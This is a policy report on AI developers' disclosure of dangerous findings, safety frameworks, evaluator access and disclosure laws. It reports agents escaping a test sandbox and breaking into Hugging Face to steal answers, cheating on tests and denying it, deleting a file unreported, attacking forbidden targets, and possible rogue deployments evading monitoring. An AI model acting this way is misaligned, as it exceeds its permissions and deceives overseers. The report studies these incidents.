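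Both kinds of developer now report nearly a third of their dangerous findings, and accident risk falls by 0.1593 percentage points instead of 0.0244. Only about a third of the advanced developers' reports are confidential. About four-fifths of the reduction in risk comes from public warnings, which are now more common and less likely to provoke a rival.

Compulsory publication does much worse in this example. If every developer had to publish every dangerous finding, rivals would know that 70 percent of the reports came from advanced developers, and they would always pursue. They are less likely to pursue after a voluntary warning because they know that many advanced developers have kept quiet. Compulsory publication would raise the accident risk by 0.2 points, while compulsory reporting through the confidential channel would lower it by 0.4 points if nothing leaked.

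The comparison depends on how much defenders can reduce the risk. If a public warning allowed them to cut it by 5 points, compulsory publication would lower the risk by 0.2 points overall, even if the rival were certain to pursue. Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has estimated them for real developers. He also assumes that the rival can still catch up; if the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival. A legal duty to report dangers could also lead developers to run fewer tests, because they can't be made to report dangers they haven't looked for.

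### How software security keeps secrets for a while

For years, software security has had a working confidential channel called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who get some time to fix it before the finder publishes the details.

The deadline gives software makers a reason to hurry. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says its researchers had spent more than a decade letting software makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team then adopted a 90-day deadline. By July 2025 it had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them before users could get a fix. Some of that success may have come from delaying fixes for other flaws, because Project Zero knows that some companies prioritize its reports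 over those without a deadline.

A flaw stays secret only until somebody else finds it, and AI has made that happen sooner. Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November, in *Policy and Disclosure*, that Project Zero would cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team chose to phase in the change because software makers warned that going straight to 30 days would expose users while the makers were still learning to work faster.

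Three days later Anthropic cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same reason, that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already using. If maintainers don't answer within 15 days, the company aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator.

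Once a fix exists, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. Project Zero has abandoned a similar wait. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the delay creates "a false sense of secrecy". The experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks supports her view.

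Shorter deadlines do not help if nobody has time to write the fixes. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws. Its models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws, many of which a person had yet to check. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reduced the checking needed by inviting Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without confirming each one first.

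Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. The security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still overdue and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Maintainers have less reason to hurry if they expect the finder to miss the deadline too.

For each finding it keeps private, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match it. This lets the company prove that it already had the finding, without helping attackers. But the list of hashes had 7,349 entries by November, which gives rivals a good idea of how productive Anthropic's models are. Ding's confidential channel would hide flaws from attackers, as coordinated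 disclosure does, but it would also hide the developer's progress from rivals.

### Mythos and "fear-based marketing"

Anthropic issued its best-known warning on 7 April 2026, when *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

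Anthropic's warning revealed a great deal about its progress, unlike Ding's imaginary warning, which reveals nothing directly. Anthropic published benchmark scores and a model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card was 244 pages long and was the company's first for a model it was not selling to the public. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, were among the partners and could use the model themselves. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic had accidentally leaked a blog post about Mythos two weeks earlier, so rivals had advance notice and the public warning gave away less than it otherwise would have.

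Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview that Ding cites. Anthropic stood to gain from the publicity, since participants would have to pay for Mythos once their credits ran out. But the flaws were mostly real. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed from Mythos and other Claude models. A warning can be both true and good for business. In Ding's model, if a warning is good for business, we cannot infer that it made people safer from the fact that the developer chose to give it.

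The public record does not show whether the announcement made rivals speed up. A week later, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted security workers access to its models, but the programme had existed since February and helps defenders, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI sped up. Ding notes that outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI changed its release schedule, or whether the warning or the benchmark scores prompted any reaction. They would need to see OpenAI's plans from before the announcement.

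OpenAI has responded quickly to news of progress at least once. It reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But the rumours concerned a mathematical result, so this case does not show how a company reacts to a safety warning.

Anthropic's private channel was also narrow at first. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened to let them share findings more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes pressure from financial regulators, most of whom had been left out of the programme. Banks rely on the same software as everyone else, so their supervisors had good reason to want the findings.

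Later warnings either split the attention among many companies or had commercial complications of their own. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. A joint letter reveals less about any one company's progress, but it also gives defenders less information. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and limited its strongest abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had to reassure governments and impress investors at the same time.

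### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had less choice about its disclosure in July. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, revealed in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the attack to the police. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

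The unravelling argument is stronger here because everyone knew that some developer had something to disclose. Hugging Face held part of the evidence, and investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI. If they had done so after OpenAI stayed silent, the silence would have looked like concealment.

OpenAI (2026) also said it published before finishing its investigation to help defenders understand the attack and to show people what AI models could now do. The models had been trying to cheat on a hacking test by stealing the answers from Hugging Face. They got out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly but reported the flaw privately to that company.

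Rivals also learned from the disclosure that OpenAI had "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the break-in. A week later, OpenAI added that this was a research prototype it had never planned to release and had since shut down. Rivals learned of a setback too, because Altman said, according to Axios, that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

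*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University as saying that OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. OpenAI promised a technical report and brought in outside investigators. Other developers that run similar tests need to know how the models escaped, but they are also OpenAI's rivals.

### Codes that the companies would not explain

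In July Anthropic published its findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The findings disclosed in December did affect systems in use. On 2 December, American security agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries about some current cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption.

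Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. A rival could use those details to judge the companies' progress, though attackers would want the methods too.

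The companies could withhold so much because defenders could already switch to newer encryption standards, which use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. People can make that switch without knowing what is wrong with the old standards. With most software flaws, though, maintainers need to know where the flaw is before they can repair it.

Secrecy still caused problems. Outsiders could not check the claims and had to rely on the companies and the government. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Anthropic had added to the confusion on the Monday by announcing an unrelated, theoretical attack on the newer standards. Bitcoin fell sharply and security companies' shares rose as investors guessed at the findings. Every other developer also learned that AI could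 find such weaknesses, which may be enough to start some of them looking.

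## Has voluntary competition on safety raised standards?

Besides warning people, a developer that finds its models dangerous can adopt better precautions and hope that its rivals copy them. Anthropic calls this a race to the top, in which customers, staff or governments reward a developer for adopting a precaution that outsiders can see, and rivals follow so as not to lose out.

Suppose developers A and B can each adopt a safeguard that costs 2, and a developer with the safeguard wins 3 in business from a rival without it. The numbers are invented, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

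| | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | −2, −2 | 1, −3 |
| A does not | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does better with the safeguard whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both adopt it. Each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had adopted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the companies, but the public benefits.

The race works only if people can see the safeguard, because they can't reward a practice they don't know about. The reward also has to exceed the cost. If the safeguard cost 4, A would do better without it whatever B did, and neither would adopt it. Rivals must also copy the practice itself, not just A's description of it. If B could satisfy customers with a document that cost 0.5 to write, A would do better to drop the safeguard and write a document too.

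### Safety frameworks since 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy made if-then promises, for example that if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta published its framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. By March 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had such a framework, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

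In its own review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) counts the quick response from OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a success. It adds that some companies have introduced classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons. The classifiers are better evidence of a race to the top than the frameworks, because a company has to build and run them.

Competition doesn't explain all of the timing, however. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before that summit, so it may have been responding to the deadline more than to Anthropic.

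The frameworks look alike but differ in what they cover and how closely companies follow them. OpenAI's framework grades hacking ability, and Astra reached the top grade in September. Anthropic has never made hacking a formal category in its policy, and the 2026 revision removed even the references to it, six weeks before the company announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws. Meta's framework tests whether a model would let attackers do something they could not do with existing tools, so a careless rival's release makes Meta's own model look less dangerous.

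Rivals sometimes check each other's work. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the tests Anthropic uses to rule out that its models could automate AI research. A competitor's researchers have the expertise and motive to find weaknesses in such tests, but they can only criticise what Anthropic publishes.

Much of what matters for safety is hidden from rivals and customers. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that GovAI researchers said at a briefing that developers often run their strongest models internally with important safeguards switched off. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test, the company had deliberately left safeguards off. When Anthropic's models hacked three companies, they were running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Customers could not have learned about either practice by comparing the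 two companies' products.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that commitment. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

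Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and moved some harder ones into the recommendations, including a security standard meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match it. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if other companies raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

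Anthropic gives several reasons. The capability thresholds were ambiguous, because a model could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge while it remained unclear whether it would help an attacker. Longer experiments took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in. The company had hoped to use each threshold as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

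Cost was another reason. Anthropic introduced the safeguards for its third safety level in May 2025, mainly against people with modest resources who wanted chemical or biological weapons, and says it did so at reasonable cost. The higher levels would have cost far more. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, protecting a model's weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible". The third level corresponds to the version of the worked example in which a safeguard costs 2 and spreads through competition. The higher levels correspond to the version in which it costs 4 and does not spread.

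Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old safety promise gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because it would then have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause.

The promise had also been weaker than it looked. From its second version in October 2024, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025, so developers had copied each other's exceptions as well as their precautions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have thought of Anthropic as "binding ourselves to the mast".

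In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. The reports also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. Williams and Freund welcome this and say that no other frontier developer explains its decisions in such a structured way. But Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review of a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted the report heavily.

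Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards, if it can do so at a similar cost. This promise makes the race to the top a written rule, but it depends on transparency. Anthropic has to act only when it has strong evidence that the competitor's safeguards are better, so a rival that keeps its safeguards secret puts no pressure on Anthropic to improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

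Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise nobody expects it to fulfil. They still worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing anything in return.

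Critics object that competition can encourage developers to be safer without ensuring that all of them are safe enough, and one careless developer can cause a disaster that harms everyone. Competition on safety has the least effect on the developers that most need to change, such as a company whose customers care only about price or a state project with no customers, but a legal minimum would apply to them too.

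Anthropic does not really dispute this. It calls effective government involvement "both necessary and achievable" and takes credit for California, New York and the European Union beginning to require frameworks like its own. In that account, voluntary competition produces a draft that legislators can later make compulsory. Williams and Freund think that if Anthropic believes its own argument about collective action, it should push harder for stronger rules.

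### Do rankings make developers more open?

If competition had made developers more transparent, outside ratings should reflect it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* rates 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from the sources of a model's training data to its economic effects. The researchers asked each company for a report on its practices and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic. They then let the companies respond to the findings.

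The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a developer could disclose a lot about a dangerous model and score well.

Part of the rise and fall comes from changes in method. In 2024 the researchers began letting companies disclose new information in reports written for the index, which produced much of the improvement. In 2025 they revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, all of which scored below the average. But scores also fell at companies already in the index, by 2 points at Amazon, 5 at Anthropic, 6 at Google, 14 at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. Changes to the indicators can't explain every loss, since some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, for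 instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

The ranking seemed to change behaviour for a while. For the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for doing so. A few of these disclosures revealed little, such as one company's statement that it had not used human labour to create training data. Others were more substantial, and several companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

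The effect did not last at the companies closest to the frontier. Of the six companies that the researchers scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all finished in the middle of the table. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a humiliating score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, a ranking can push the worst performers to improve but gives companies little reason to aim for the top.

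IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, scored highest. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers may demand this information before they buy, which would provide the reward a race to the top needs. The three companies also have less to lose by being open because none is a frontier developer. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that scores mainly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than industry-wide incentives.

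### Cheating rates

Customers have a more direct interest in whether an AI agent does the job it claims to have done. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, or finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the task. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

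OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Google's models ranged from 8 percent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

The tracker is only days old, so it can't yet have changed what developers do. The public ranking did not cause Gemini 4 Neon's better score, because Google released the model before the tracker launched. Google already had a commercial reason to reduce cheating, since customers don't want to pay for work an agent has faked. The gap between Google's two models may also have other causes, such as size.

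Competition should work less well for dangers to people other than the customer. Gray Swan also tests models' safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, and a single attempt gets past them 1.4 percent of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. A company choosing a model to write software has little reason to pay more for stronger safeguards of this kind, so the reward for them would have to come from governments or worried staff.

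A ranking can also mislead if developers train their models to pass the test, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private. Comparing results from different tests can mislead too. In July the UK's AISI found that all five frontier models it tested had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Gray Swan used different tasks, so its lower numbers in December do not show that models had become more honest.

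### Letting outsiders in

Published frameworks and scores cover what developers choose to show or what testers can find in a released model. To learn more, outsiders need access that only the developer can give. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions they might get wrong, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company could compare its approach with a rival's without revealing how it trained its models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies also nearly agreed on a deal for such testing.

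The evaluator METR got much deeper access in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered a questionnaire about the models' abilities, how their staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its confidential information could be published, and METR wrote a joint report on all four.

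METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected them to become considerably better at this within months. The companies would not have volunteered such a finding in their marketing, but they had no right to veto the report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

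METR is candid about how much it gave up in return. Until a company approved its information for release, it could leave without the public learning that it had taken part. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth developer took part and withdrew. The economic argument that silence looks suspicious does not apply here, because outsiders would not know that the company had taken part.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. It also tried not to invite comparisons between them. This may have helped to keep all four in the project, but it removed much of their incentive to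 improve, because readers can't reward the company that monitors its agents best if they can't tell which one it is.

METR's next major investigation covered only OpenAI, which brought METR in after the Hugging Face break-in. METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI also published its own technical report, which showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. The investigators had access to the agents' records, but they used AI tools to go through them, and one of the GovAI researchers whom Gioino quotes called those tools "super, super unreliable".

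Developers can also withdraw voluntary access. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. Three days later, AISI published results for a model it had tested before release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) found that the model attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Giving AISI access had therefore led to an embarrassing publication for OpenAI, which could reasonably decide not to give access again, especially if its rivals were refusing.

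### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that both companies had sought significant power over what evaluators could publish.

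The companies worried most about embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices and could carry its secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having the developer's staff watch these evaluators, and banning anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But the ban would also prevent an evaluator from comparing two developers' safeguards firsthand.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms until those firms understood how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

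The talks also moved quickly. Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, but by 8 October Anthropic's negotiations with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

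An evaluator's independence depends on more than the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator that expects to need the developer's permission again has a reason to be lenient, whatever its contract allows.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The same conflict affected OpenAI's own staff. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some of the material allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the public statements both sides made a week later.

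OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not explain what the researchers had done.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made other employees less willing to disagree openly about safety.

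Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared, and OpenAI considers that material confidential. Both accounts could be partly true, since the same document may be useful to an evaluator and sensitive for the company. Whatever OpenAI intended, employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share now have a strong reason to tell METR less. That would weaken an outside investigation even if METR could publish everything it wrote.

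### Evidence or verdicts

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the debate about checking developers' claims has started in the wrong place, because the claims are too vague for anyone to verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and a good score on a published test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. She therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish their conclusions with as much of that evidence as possible.

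Publication would help developers learn from each other. Cotra says companies find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information with competitors in private, so their researchers learn what others are doing mainly from public reports. Existing reports rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and test whether it works. If she is right, developers could hardly run a race to the top even if they all wanted to, because they couldn't see each other's practices well enough to imitate them.

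She also wants to bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster development than company staff would, so they would probably strike a different balance between speed and safety. They could also use published evidence to check the evaluators. If an investigator announces only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, and developers can hire whoever is easiest on them.

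Cotra accepts that some secrets will remain. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out its code and the prompts it gave to AI tools. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic was much further from her ideal.

Developers have reason to worry about trade secrets, because the same evidence can reveal both risk and progress. To judge how soon AI might automate AI research, an evaluator needs to know how much it already speeds up the company's work, which a rival would also want to know. A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Details of how a company monitors its agents probably reveal less about its capabilities, and another company would need them to copy its safeguards.

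Cotra's proposal is therefore strongest for safety methods and incidents, and weakest for measurements of research speed. Delaying publication of those measurements might satisfy both sides better than permanently redacting them. Methods tend to leak within months anyway, so a developer would lose little by letting an evaluator publish the withheld evidence a year later. That would be too late to influence decisions about the model, but outside scientists could still check whether the evaluator's judgement had been sound.

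## How do laws change what it costs to disclose?

A developer can withdraw an outside evaluator's access whenever it likes, unless a law prevents this. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups complained to the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Legislators can compel developers to disclose, and they can also make disclosure less burdensome. Some existing laws may make it more burdensome, although nobody designed them to.

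### Four levers

Suppose two developers have each found the same flaw in their own models. If only one discloses it, that developer loses a hypothetical $4 million in sales to the other, whose model looks safer. If both disclose it, customers have no reason to switch, so neither loses sales. A legal duty to disclose therefore removes the penalty for disclosing alone, provided it covers every developer that customers might switch to.

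Fines make it more expensive to hide a flaw. If disclosing a flaw would cost a developer $10 million in lost business and the fine for hiding it is $1 million, the developer saves money by hiding it even if the regulator is certain to find out. If the fine is $600 million, disclosure is cheaper when the chance of discovery exceeds 1.7 percent.

Protection from liability lowers the cost of disclosure. Suppose $6 million of the $10 million cost would come from lawsuits that rely on the developer's own report. If plaintiffs can't use the report as evidence, disclosure costs only $4 million, and a smaller fine for concealment is enough to make disclosure the cheaper option.

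Legislators can also limit who reads a report. Compulsory publication may show rivals how far a developer has got and prompt them to speed up, so most disclosure laws require developers to send sensitive material to an authority and let them leave trade secrets out of what they publish. Developers accept this kind of duty more readily, but they can also use the trade-secret exemption to hide embarrassing information.

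### California, New York and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) required the largest developers to have safety frameworks from January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced most of the original text with wording close to California's.

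New York weakened its RAISE Act considerably to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final law also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

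Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed steps developers can follow to show they comply. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

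| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models sold or released in the EU; stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
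| What is published | Safety framework; a report on each new model, including summaries of risk assessments | Same, but the framework must describe practices "in detail" | Summary of training content; under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes only to an authority | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a statement of who owns the developer | Technical documentation on request; incident reports; under the code, full frameworks and model reports |
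| Incident deadlines | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Trade secrets | Developer may redact them but must describe and justify the redaction | Same | Officials must protect them; published summaries may omit them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
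| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act; the code also forbids retaliation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million for a violation in Europe but only $1 million for one in California. Fines for several violations could add up, but California's fine gives a developer little financial reason to disclose something if it expects to lose a large contract by doing so. The developer probably cares more about its reputation and its relationship with the state than about the fine.

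Laws in California and New York give outsiders protections they lacked under voluntary frameworks. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. In METR's joint study of four companies, by contrast, readers learned of a redaction only if METR judged it highly relevant to the conclusions. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

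A large developer can also face a fine for breaking its own framework. The risk of a fine makes its promises more credible, but gives it a reason to promise less. If it weakens the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Critics will then know about the change, but neither state sets a minimum safety standard that would prevent it.

California officials receive incident reports and internal risk summaries through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. California and New York both exempt these reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Customers may learn how often models cause trouble but not which developers made them. This protects developers that report, but it also removes most of the commercial pressure on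 them to improve.

The internal summaries make it somewhat harder for developers to avoid looking for dangers. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses the risk from models it uses internally, and must follow that framework, but it can still choose an undemanding test. SB 53 does not make outside testing more burdensome, because giving a model to an evaluator does not count as deploying it and so does not trigger a public report.

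Because New York copied California's law, a developer can write one framework for both states. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect California's choices about how to carry out its law to matter well beyond the state (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Incidents that may fall outside the law

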